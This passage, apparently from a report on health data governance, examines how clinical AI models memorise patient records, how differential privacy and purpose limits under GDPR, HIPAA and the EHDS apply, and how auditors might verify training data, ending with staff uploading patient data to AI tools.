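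The project ran under approvals for COVID-19 research, in a programme coordinated by the British Heart Foundation's Data Science Centre. Some of the data came from GP records that the NHS had collected during the pandemic for COVID-19 planning and research. The researchers could therefore use Foresight only for work related to COVID-19, although a model that predicts all kinds of medical events could be used for much else.

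The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected through their joint IT committee, saying they hadn't known that the data would be used to train an AI model. They questioned whether the project had followed the agreed procedures and matched what patients would expect. NHS England stressed the controls on the data but paused the project in June 2025 while it looked into the concerns.

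The dispute over Foresight concerned the purpose of the training, which a release review doesn't cover. It didn't depend on whether the weights were anonymous, because the team had said that the model would stay inside the environment with the data. The team had told *New Scientist* that it hadn't yet tested the model for memorisation but was considering doing so. Those tests would be essential if anyone wanted to use Foresight in hospitals, because either the weights would have to leave the environment or many more people would need access to the model inside it.

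## What a model learns from records and which part the rules limit

A good result on a memorisation test wouldn't have satisfied the doctors who objected to Foresight, because they were worried about what the records were used for. A rule that limits what a model learns could limit any of four things:

- which records enter training, such as the scan of a woman who has opted out
- which facts about individuals persist in the weights, such as her later cancer diagnosis
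- which general patterns the model learns, such as the link between a nodule's shape and cancer
- what people later use the model for, such as reading scans or pricing insurance

Permits, consent, notices and opt-outs determine which records enter training. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that lawmakers wrote HIPAA and the GDPR mainly to govern how data is handled, so these laws give little guidance on information that leaks through a model's weights and answers.

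### Facts about individuals

A model can make a correct prediction about a patient without having memorized her record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it shouldn't do so in a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

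The researchers try to tell the two apart by changing a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and checking whether the prediction disappears. This test is suggestive at best, because many diagnoses depend on age. In one case, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to hospital after falls. The researchers flagged this as suspicious, but a doctor might also have suspected alcohol abuse.

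#### Coded records

In a cleaner test, Stibbe and colleagues added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a model on the result. Medical knowledge can't predict a random letter, so a model that recovers it better than chance must have retained something about that patient. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recovery, the model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others. A small model that they deliberately overfitted on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

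The researchers ran two further tests on a model trained without the letters. When it completed long records, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others. They then took patients with a diagnosis of depression and prompted the model with just enough of each record to make the prompt unique, leaving the diagnosis out. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so the model revealed nothing extra about the training patients. But the prompts were short, and the diagnosis sometimes comes later in a record than the part the test covered.

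#### Clinical notes

The results for free text are much worse. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an open language model with about nine billion weights on 378,035 notes from 192 small American family practices. The notes still contained names. The team included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to see how serious the harm could be.

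It then prompted the model to write notes about particular patients. When the prompt held only what an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model copied little and its guesses about diagnoses were close to chance. The next prompts gave the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice, as an appointment reminder might. With these prompts, 95.9% of the generated notes contained passages copied from the patient's real notes, from nearly three of them on average. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.91 for identifying patients who had had an abortion and 0.82 for identifying those with HIV.

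To check that this came from memory, the researchers gave the model the same kind of prompt for similar patients outside the training data. The scores fell to about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV.

The scores count only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV across all the prompts. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. Removing names before training would probably have reduced the leakage. The researchers also didn't test a finished chatbot. Still, a receptionist or a violent partner could easily know the details that appear in an appointment reminder.

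Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, which makes the problem worse because the same private passage appears many times in the training data. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but standard methods for removing duplicates miss slightly altered copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that such a copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

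The ratio of data to weights may also explain part of the difference. Stibbe and colleagues' main model had about six tokens of data for every weight, while the family practice model had about nine weights for every token. The models differ in other ways, including the names in the notes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

#### How much data is enough?

If memorisation falls as datasets grow, a developer might reduce it by collecting more records. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the risk falls. They took image models already trained on general pictures and trained a new final layer for tasks such as classifying microscope images of tissue. They then tried to identify which images they had used for this training. They measured the attacker's advantage, the share of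 training images correctly flagged minus the share of other images wrongly flagged.

On average, the advantage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class (a category such as "tumour" or "no tumour"), so four times as many examples halve it. For the most exposed image, halving the advantage takes about 13 times as many.

The researchers then estimated how many examples would reduce the attack's success to the level that strict differential privacy (ε = 1, explained below) would allow. For a task with two classes and an attacker who wrongly flags one image in ten, the average image needs about 160 examples per class. The most exposed image needs about seven million, which is more than the number of patients with any rare disease. These numbers are extrapolations, but they matter legally because under the EDPB's draft guidelines an attack can count as successful if it works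 against one person.

Training a whole model from scratch on sensitive data is probably riskier than training only the last layer, as the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's summary *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?* also notes. It quotes Antti Honkela, one of the researchers, who concludes that developers of health AI need techniques such as differential privacy.

#### Who is most exposed

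Patients whose records look unusual are at the greatest risk. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained 200 small chest X-ray classifiers per experiment, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients a classifier was trained on. They cite a larger audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, who found that the risk is concentrated in a small fraction of patients.

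Askari and Golnari found practically no connection between how easily a model can read a patient's sex, age or race from an image and how much it leaks about that patient. Leakage depended on how atypical the patient was, how long the training lasted and how large the classifier was. With the simplest classifier, 1.4% of patients were highly exposed. With a larger one trained on the same images, 59.6% were, although it was no better at detecting disease. Both figures may be too high because the underlying image model had already been trained on pictures from this dataset, but developers can apparently remove much of the risk by choosing a smaller classifier, without making disease detection worse.

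*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that the smallest subgroups were the most exposed in all its datasets, which include banking and medical survey data. The 2025 investigation by Tonekaboni and colleagues singles out patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the hospital dataset it used, and patients with a diagnosis that appears only once. Such patients are easier to recognise if anything about them leaks.

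### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit in advance, whatever attack someone tries later. Let M be a training procedure with random noise in it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes a certain patient's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of models that the training could produce,

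Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely one patient's data can make any result. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit, and the calculation below ignores it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record was in the training data, so the odds are 1 to 1. Examining the model can raise those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the highest possible probability is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If ε is 1, this is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. If ε is 8, it is 2,981 / 2,982, or 99.97%.

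| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an observer's confidence in a guess to rise from very low to 75%. Real attackers usually do far worse than the bound allows, so a model trained this way may still be safe in practice. But the case for its safety then depends on tests, because the mathematical guarantee alone is very weak.

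A differential privacy guarantee can cover each scan or each patient. If a developer applies ε = 1 to each scan, a woman with five scans has a combined guarantee of roughly ε = 5. An observer who starts at even odds could then become up to 99.3% confident that her scans were in the training data. An access body that receives only the value of ε should ask whether it applies to each scan or each patient.

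#### What it costs in accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured this trade-off on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained models to recognise five findings, starting from different existing models. The table gives the average score over the five datasets, where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

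| Starting model | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Trained on unlabelled everyday photographs | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

The starting model affects performance more than ε does. At the strictest setting, a model pretrained on chest X-rays loses about five points, while one pretrained only on labelled photographs loses nearly 18.

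Most of the loss also comes from adding even weak privacy protection. In the third row, going from no privacy to ε = 9 lowers the score by 4.1 points, and tightening to ε = 1 lowers it by only another 0.9. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) has a similar result, with a score that falls from 88.8 to 76.6 at ε = 8.6 and then only to 74.5 at ε = 1. Developers often choose a loose budget to preserve accuracy, but with a good starting model they may gain very little. With a poor starting model and a small dataset, a strict budget can lower the score sharply. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the model that started from labelled photographs scored 76.4 at ε = 9 and 59.4 at ε = 1.

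The guarantee in the third row covers only the patients in the final round of training and doesn't protect those whose X-rays produced the starting model. The guarantee in the fourth row covers both groups, but with a larger tradeoff.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also cite a review of 74 medical studies, which found that models remain clinically useful near ε = 10 but commonly lose accuracy near ε = 1, especially with small and varied groups of patients. Accuracy therefore often falls most for the patients who most need protection. A cap on each person's influence stops the model from memorising a patient with a rare disease, but it also makes the disease harder to learn. Tobaben and colleagues are more optimistic and say the loss of accuracy is often negligible with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good starting model. The chest X-ray results suggest that accuracy can be harder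 to maintain with medical images.

### General patterns

Differential privacy places no limit on what a model trained without a woman's record can work out about her from other people's records.

Opting out keeps a patient's record out of the dataset, but it can make almost no difference to what a model infers about her. Suppose a developer trains a model on the remaining patients, and 10,000 of them have the same age, prescriptions and blood results as she does. Of these, 3,000 have depression. If someone enters her details, the model will estimate her risk of depression at about 30%. If she had allowed the use of her record and did not have depression, the proportion would have been 3,000 out of 10,001, which is still about 30%.

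The experiment by Stibbe and colleagues, designed for another purpose, contains a real example. The model had never seen the records of its comparison patients, yet depression appeared in 16.8% of its continuations for those who had the diagnosis and 12.0% for those who didn't. The difference is small because the researchers kept clinical clues to a minimum. A model given a full record, or years of shopping data, would have many more clues.

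An opt-out could change the pattern a model learns if very many people used it. But if most people with a certain condition withdrew, the model would become unreliable for the group that had tried to protect itself. Peluso Lopes (2026) warns in *Secondary Use of Health Data for Training Generative AI Models* that the EHDS opt-out may make it hard for developers to meet the EU AI Act's requirement of sufficiently representative data.

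Rainer Mühlhoff, a German philosopher of technology, considers this a gap in the law. According to heise online's *Philosopher*, a report on a talk, he pointed out that predictions also affect third parties who never consented, and that data protection law hardly covers them. The gap is narrower once someone applies the model to a named person. A prediction that a particular woman is depressed is information about her health, and in the EU the organisation that makes it needs legal grounds under the GDPR. The law does little while the model exists but nobody has entered her details.

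To close this gap, it makes more sense to regulate how people use the patterns than to restrict the patterns themselves, because medical research exists to find them. The link between smoking and lung cancer lets a doctor or an insurer draw conclusions about every smoker who took no part in the studies. Few people would want less of that knowledge, and the harm depends on who draws the conclusion and what they do with it.

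### Is a model only a statistic?

CNIL calls a model a "statistical representation" of its training data and says the representation can be accurate enough to disclose some of that data. Japan's new exception for "statistical creation" comes close to treating a model as only a set of general patterns, like a published table.

The claim that a model is a statistic is correct for some models. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the few coefficients of a simple linear regression are computed from summary statistics. At the other extreme, Stibbe and colleagues' overfitted model was close to a lookup table for 1,000 patients. Training produced the weights in both cases, so someone has to test a model to find out whether it is a statistic.

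The claim also leaves out what people can do with the model. A table may show that 12% of hospital patients have a diagnosis of depression, while a diagnostic model takes one patient's history and returns an estimate for that patient. Even if the model contains nothing about any individual, it is built to produce statements about individuals. A law that exempts statistics because they don't affect anyone in particular therefore relies on an assumption that is false for diagnostic models.

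In American law, HIPAA's de-identification standard applies to the records before training, and if they met it, HIPAA doesn't regulate the model built from them. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that a test showing that a model reproduces patients' records might give the organisation the "actual knowledge" that the safe harbor method rules out, which gives developers who fear that result a reason not to test. It is uncertain how the "actual knowledge" requirement applies to models.

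### What the model is later used for

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose extending purpose limitation from data to models. In their example, patients consent to the use of their data in clinical research. The researchers anonymise the data and train a model, and the GDPR then no longer applies to the data or the model. Someone else can use the model to score insurance customers or screen job applicants.

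The proposal would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose and use it only for that purpose, according to the abstract of the 2025 journal version in The Living Library's *Updating purpose limitation for AI*. In a talk, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) said that the rule should also cover anonymised training datasets, since anyone who has the dataset can train a model for a new purpose.

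The proposal exposes an odd feature of EU law, which restricts a developer's use of a model less when the model protects patients' privacy better. The GDPR's purpose limitation applies to a model that still contains personal data, but a developer whose model is anonymous can sell it to anyone for nearly any lawful use. This makes sense if the only aim is to keep patients' secrets, but less sense to patients who allowed the use of their data because they wanted to help other patients.

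#### Do the EHDS prohibitions follow a released model?

It is debatable whether the EHDS's list of prohibited uses still applies after a model has left the secure environment.

The regulation's wording supports the view that its limits on data use also cover a trained model. If a model's weights may leave the secure processing environment only as "non-personal electronic health data", they are still electronic health data, and the company obtained them through its permit. On this reading, an insurer with a permit couldn't use the model to set premiums.

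This reading has two difficulties. First, Article 73 governs what may leave the environment and was probably written with statistics in mind, and it would be strange if a published table of cancer rates permanently carried a list of forbidden uses. Second, the insurer could still argue that it relied on its customers' questionnaires and not on the permit data.

The rules limit a third party even less. Suppose the Lyon company sells its tumour detector to a software firm, which adapts it to estimate life expectancy for insurers. The software firm never applied for a permit and made no promises to the access body. A court might hold the Lyon company responsible if it knew about the plan, but probably not otherwise.

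Access bodies could reduce the uncertainty through the special conditions that a permit may contain. One condition could require the company to state the model's intended uses and to bind its customers to them by contract. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) sets out similar terms. Its standard "research" right lets the holder reuse a trained model, but only for research and without giving third parties access to it. Other rights allow commercial use of the model's output or of the model itself. Patients can't enforce a contract between the company and its customers, and the access body would need some way to learn of a breach.

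#### Objections to purpose limits on models

Many models have no single purpose. Epic's model of medical histories predicts whatever comes next in a chart. Its developer could state the purpose as "improving health care", which would permit almost any use, or list hundreds of uses and ask permission for each new one. Foresight's restriction to COVID-19 research raised the same problem.

A strict rule that kept every model to its first purpose would also block useful adaptation. In the chest X-ray experiments, reusing a model trained on another hospital's patients reduced the performance lost to strict privacy from about 18 points to five. Under such a rule, developers would have to start from models trained on photographs and would probably choose weaker privacy to recover some of the lost performance. The rule would have to define purposes broadly enough to cover related medical work, for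 example by allowing any use in care or health research and excluding insurance, hiring and marketing.

Another objection is that lawmakers should regulate the harmful use directly. An insurer can build a discriminatory model from data it bought legally, and its customers are no better off than if the model had been built from hospital records. The EU AI Act already treats recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, which it doesn't generally ban but for which it imposes duties on the companies involved. Regulating the use is better for the person who is refused a policy, because the rules apply whatever data the model was built from.

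It doesn't address the concern about trust, however. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff count the loss of public trust among the risks of reuse, and people who expect their scans to end up in a hiring tool have a good reason to opt out. So there is a case for having both rules, but applying the limit on models only to those trained on records that patients supplied for care or research. That limit would still be hard to enforce, because anyone can copy released weights and adapt them until their origin is hard to recognise. It would work best for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

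### The regimes compared

Every regime has rules about which records enter training, but none directly limits the general patterns a model may learn. The regimes differ most in how they treat later use and facts about individuals.

| Regime | Records that enter training | Facts about individuals that persist | General patterns | Later use of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Legal ground needed, with compatibility presumed for research | Model stays under the GDPR unless extraction is very unlikely | No limit | Purpose limitation applies only if the model contains personal data |
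| HIPAA | Category of use decides, with no limit on de-identified data | De-identification before training, no test of the model | No limit | No limit except by contract |
| EHDS | Permit for one of six purposes, with an opt-out | Release review | No limit, though the permit must serve health | Prohibited uses bind the permit holder, but may not cover a released model |
| India's data protection act | Consent or a listed use, with an exemption for research | No specific rule for models | No limit | No specific rule for models |
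| Japan, certified producers | Notice and opt-out, then supply through a certified company | Altered data, and a ban on identifying patients | No limit | Coded data only for medical research and development, effect on models unclear |
| Japan, statistics exception | Published announcement, no opt-out among the conditions | The result must not be information about an individual | No limit, since finding them is the permitted aim | Data must serve only statistics, effect on models unclear |
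| Data trust | Trustee decides under the trust deed | Trustee can demand tests or differential privacy | Trustee can refuse a project, but not stop others learning the same pattern | Trustee can restrict it by contract |

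## Auditing reuse from records, logs and training runs

Suppose the Lyon company has finished its tumour detector, and a patient group wants to know whether it kept to its permit. An auditor might need to establish two different claims:

- The company trained the model on exactly the dataset in its permit.
- The company never trained the model on certain other data, such as the scan of a woman who had opted out.

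Proof that a company used the permitted scans and nothing else would also rule out the woman's scan, if hers wasn't among them. But a developer can usually show that it used the permitted scans, not that it used nothing else. It can hand over the dataset and the training code and let the auditor repeat part of the work. To exclude the woman's scan, it has to account for everything that ever influenced the weights, including earlier training runs and any existing model it started from. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it scraped and then on a data trust's data. Its records of the second stage could be complete and accurate and still contain nothing about the scraped data.

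Comparing weights doesn't reliably show whether a scan was used in training either. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that no two training runs end in exactly the same weights, because hardware introduces small random differences. One scan among 200,000 may change the weights by less than those differences do. The paper also cites researchers who forged training records for small neural networks to support false claims about the data.

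So although tests on the finished model can help, an auditor also needs evidence about how the developer made it.

### Permits and published results

The permit register is the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Access bodies publish applications as well as decisions, so a patient group could read the Lyon company's plans in advance. Under the European Union's EHDS regulation, they must also publish the results the company reports and any action they take against it for breaking the rules.

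Comparing a company's paper with its data permit can reveal scans from a hospital that the permit doesn't list, and someone should then ask where they came from. But if the permit lasts ten years and the company has another 18 months to publish, its results could appear eleven and a half years after the permit began.

Access bodies must also report every two years on their audits of data users and the fines they imposed. The regulation doesn't require them to publish each audit, so a patient group may learn that audits took place but not whether anyone audited the Lyon company.

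People whose rights or interests have been harmed can complain to the access body, and the company must cooperate with the body's work. If the woman who opted out complains that the company used her scan anyway, the access body must pass her complaint and the information it holds to the data protection authority. But she would first need a reason to suspect the company, and she can't find one in the register, because it lists datasets rather than patients.

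### The dispute over activity logs

The next source of evidence is the secure processing environment itself. Its operator can keep three kinds of log:

- An access log records who entered which service and when.
- A transfer log records what users brought in or took out.
- An activity log records what users did while they were inside.

The EHDS requires access and activity logs. Lehväslaiho and colleagues accept access and transfer logs as standard practice, but they call the duty to log activities "highly contentious" and say that very few existing services record everything users do.

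Lehväslaiho and colleagues object to full recording for two main reasons. They consider it a severe violation of researchers' privacy, because the access body has already vetted these people and the logs would also cover actions that have nothing to do with patients' data. They also argue that the logs would be of little use. The logs would be huge, expensive to keep and hard to analyse, and a graphical program can do almost anything with data in its memory without leaving a meaningful trace. They would rather rely on stored copies of every export.

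The privacy objection seems weaker than the practical one. Researchers who work with the records of 200,000 patients can reasonably expect some supervision, and the regulation requires it. The practical objection is that a log of every click wouldn't necessarily show that a program had read a forbidden file, and an auditor might need months to find out.

However, stored exports can't replace a record of the training. If the access body keeps a copy of the tumour detector, an expert can test it years later, but the copy doesn't include a list of the scans used to train it. For AI projects, it would be more useful to log which files each training job read, which version of the code it ran and which weights it produced. CSC's link between its secure desktop and a supercomputer would suit this, because researchers submit a file describing each job, and the operator could record the jobs without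 monitoring what they type.

Even a good log names only the account holder, and UK Biobank's experience with borrowed accounts shows that someone else may have been using the account. The one-year minimum for keeping logs applies only to access, and an access body that kept them for only a year would have no first-year logs to examine in the third year of a permit. It is also unclear who should examine the logs. Lehväslaiho and colleagues want the operator to do the routine monitoring and pass serious findings to the access body, and they ask the Commission to settle this in its technical rules.

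The logs also cover only what happens inside the environment. A transfer log may show that the company brought in a model it had already trained elsewhere, but not which patients' scans it had used to train that model.

### What developers have to document

An auditor depends largely on the developer's own records for anything that happened elsewhere. *Dataset lineage* is a record of where data came from, how people changed it and which models they trained with it. With good lineage, the Lyon company could trace the released weights back to a training job, then to the version of the dataset it used, and then to the hospitals that supplied the scans. It could also list every model trained on a particular patient's record.

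Some of this information exists before the company receives the data. The EHDS quality label also covers the source of the data and any merging or linking with other datasets. An access body that suspects an error must check the label and revoke it if the dataset does not meet the label's requirements.

The label should also help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission must take Article 10 of the act into account when designing the label. Article 10 sets data rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic products. Developers must address where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The Lyon company would therefore have to acknowledge that hospitals made the scans to treat patients. It would describe its training data in unpublished technical documentation, which authorities can read. They can also demand access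 to the training data itself. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

The AI Act requires a public summary of training data for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, companies describe the data in broad categories, such as public datasets, licensed private datasets, web pages and user data. A patient could learn from a summary that a company had licensed data from private sources, but not that the data included her record. The tumour detector performs one task, so the company wouldn't have to publish a summary.

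Authorities can get detailed information about diagnostic products, while the public gets a rough outline of the largest models. In both cases the developer writes the documents. An auditor can check the documents for contradictions, but a company that secretly added 5,000 scans to its training data would presumably leave those scans out of its lineage records too.

### Fixing the dataset before training

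A developer could still change its records after someone asks a question, but a *hash* can prevent this for the dataset. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that works as its fingerprint. Changing a single pixel in a scan gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If the access body publishes the dataset's fingerprint when it issues the permit, the developer can't later present a different dataset as the original.

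With one fingerprint for the whole dataset, an auditor would need every scan to check it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. For a set of a million records, it works as follows:

1. The access body computes a hash of each record. It adds a random number to each one first, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a simple record and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves about half a million.
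3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, and publishes it.

A tree for a million records has 20 levels below its root, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To show that a woman's record is in the set, the access body gives the auditor her record, its random number and 20 other hashes, one from each level. The auditor hashes the record with its random number, joins the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the final result matches the published root, her record is in the set. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes each, and the auditor sees nobody else's data. A set a thousand times larger would need only ten more hashes.

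The same tree can show that a record is not in it, if the access body sorts the records by patient code before building it. Suppose the woman's code is 48,212. The access body shows that 48,210 and 48,213 are next to each other in the tree, so hers is not between them. This takes about 40 hashes, and the auditor has to trust that the access body sorted the records correctly.

This proves only that the woman's record isn't in the published set. The company may still have trained on it, because the hospital still has her scan and could have sent the company a second copy under a contract. Searching the company's other datasets for the scan's hash might miss that copy, because cropping a scan or saving it in another format changes its hash.

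The EHDS doesn't require access bodies to publish such a root. Publishing one would take few resources, and the Commission could add the requirement to its technical rules for secure environments.

### Linking the dataset to the weights

A published root fixes the dataset, but the auditor still needs evidence that the company trained the model on it. Researchers have proposed three main ways to provide that evidence.

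#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of the machine, called a *trusted execution environment*. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts the data in memory and protects both data and code even if someone has taken over the operating system. Such hardware can also sign a statement about the code it has loaded, a form of *attestation*. For a training run, the program would hash the dataset as it reads it and hash the weights when it finishes. The signed statement would link the code, the dataset and the model.

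An auditor who trusts the hardware learns that a training run read a particular dataset and nothing else, provided the attested code accepts no other input. But in October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server, including a developer who owns it, could extract the keys that sign attestations. The attack matters less in a secure environment that a public body controls, because the developer has no physical access to the machines.

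The tools are also new. AICert, a tool for verifiable training from the French company Mithril Security, was still under development in August 2025, so RAND warned against using it in production.

#### Training transcripts

Choi and colleagues proposed a method that needs no special processors. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which consists of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor checks it in three ways.

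The auditor first checks the order of the training examples. The developer must derive this order and the random starting weights from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example would change the whole order, so a developer can't finish training and then look for a more acceptable dataset that would fit the same weights.

The next check relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting examples it has just seen in training than comparable new ones. The auditor takes a sample of the examples from each stretch of training and checks whether the weights saved immediately afterwards show this effect. The effect is missing if the developer invented the saved weights.

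Finally, the auditor repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the saved weights, allowing for hardware differences.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to detect several kinds of forged transcript and used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any stretches of training that were repeated. In one test, they secretly added data from another source to a single stretch, in an amount equal to 5% of the declared data. Sampling didn't reveal the addition, because an auditor can't sample undeclared examples. But the weights had changed by an unusual amount, and repeating that stretch exposed the added data.

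The method's developers acknowledge that it misses a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training. That is a serious gap for patients, because one person's scan adds very little data. The method could catch a company that secretly doubled its dataset, but it would be of little help to a patient who opted out.

The sampling test may also work less well for a tumour detector than for a language model. Choi and colleagues expect that it may need changes for image models, which developers often train for many passes over a smaller dataset. They don't know whether the effect it relies on persists under differential privacy, so a developer who uses that technique to protect patients might be harder to audit.

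Health data raises another difficulty because the auditor needs both the patients' records and the model's weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal, addresses this by having the auditor hold only hashes and running the checks on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The secure environments of the EHDS would suit such checks if the access body ran them before deleting the dataset. After deletion, the access body would need the stored formula for rebuilding the dataset, which it keeps only if the data user asks, so a company that wanted to avoid an audit could choose not to ask.

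#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Without showing an auditor the scans or the weights, a company could prove that a certain training procedure, applied to the dataset with the published root, produced the weights with a certain hash.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes several steps towards proving how a model was trained. Garg and colleagues proposed zero-knowledge proofs of training and measured which parts take the most computation. A system called Kaizen then combined the proofs of many training steps more efficiently. With ZkAudit, a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about either, and could in principle ask whether the dataset contains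 a certain patient code.

The main obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a much faster proof method for adapting an existing language model by training only a small set of added weights. Each step takes about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of that set, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second, which is nearly ideal for an auditor. But the proof doesn't cover the data originally used to train the existing model.

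Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's test performance rather than its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Proving the main calculations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This is useful if a company exaggerates its model's abilities, but it provides no evidence about which records the company used.

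| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published root of the dataset | Nobody changed the dataset later, and a given record is or isn't in it | Whether the developer trained on it, and any second copy of the data |
| Attested hardware | This run read this dataset and produced these weights | Earlier training of the starting model, and attacks by whoever owns the machine |
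| Training transcript | The weights very probably came from the declared data, without large additions | A few extra records, and earlier training unless the transcript includes it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated procedure and dataset turned the starting weights into the final ones | Earlier training of the starting model, and whether the developer obtained the data lawfully |

None of these methods can rule out that the company secretly trained a different model on the same scans. Preventing that requires control over copies of the scans, which a secure environment provides better than any proof. The Lyon company would probably do best to start from random weights or a model with documented training data, and to do all the training inside the environment. The access body would publish the root and log every job. This would give strong evidence that the company used only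 the permitted scans, without computationally heavy cryptography. A company that trains on its own computers can't offer the same assurance as easily.

### Weill Cornell's disclosure

Actual cases of misuse have come to light less systematically. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and healthcare provider in New York, disclosed that people it didn't name had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that this was done without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The data included medical record numbers, examination numbers, dates, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no patient names.

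The entries took place between 10 and 20 June, according to yam News, a Taiwanese site that cites The HIPAA Journal. Weill Cornell learned of them on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last entry. It published its notice 60 days later, the longest HIPAA lets an organisation wait before notifying patients of a breach. Stempniak doesn't report how the institution found out or how many patients the breach affected.

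A permit register wouldn't have exposed this, since nobody had asked for permission. Access logs might not have either, because people who do radiology research often have good reason to open radiology records. A log of files leaving the hospital's network could have caught it, but only if someone had been checking the log for transfers to AI tools.

Other institutions disclosed similar cases in 2026. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026) reports that someone mistakenly uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May, during a study that an ethics board had approved. An auditor who checked only the approval would have missed the upload. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). In Washington state,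 an employee of a mental health facility used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medication.

In each case, the public account came from the institution responsible for the data. Many similar incidents probably never become public. In a HIPAA Journal survey, 40% of hospital staff said they had seen colleagues use unauthorised AI tools, and 20% said they had used them themselves.

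Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for all the data involved to be deleted. It can't tell from its own logs whether the data was deleted or whether anyone had already trained a model on it. Only the operators of the AI tools have those records.

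## Auditing reuse from the model, and removing what should not be there

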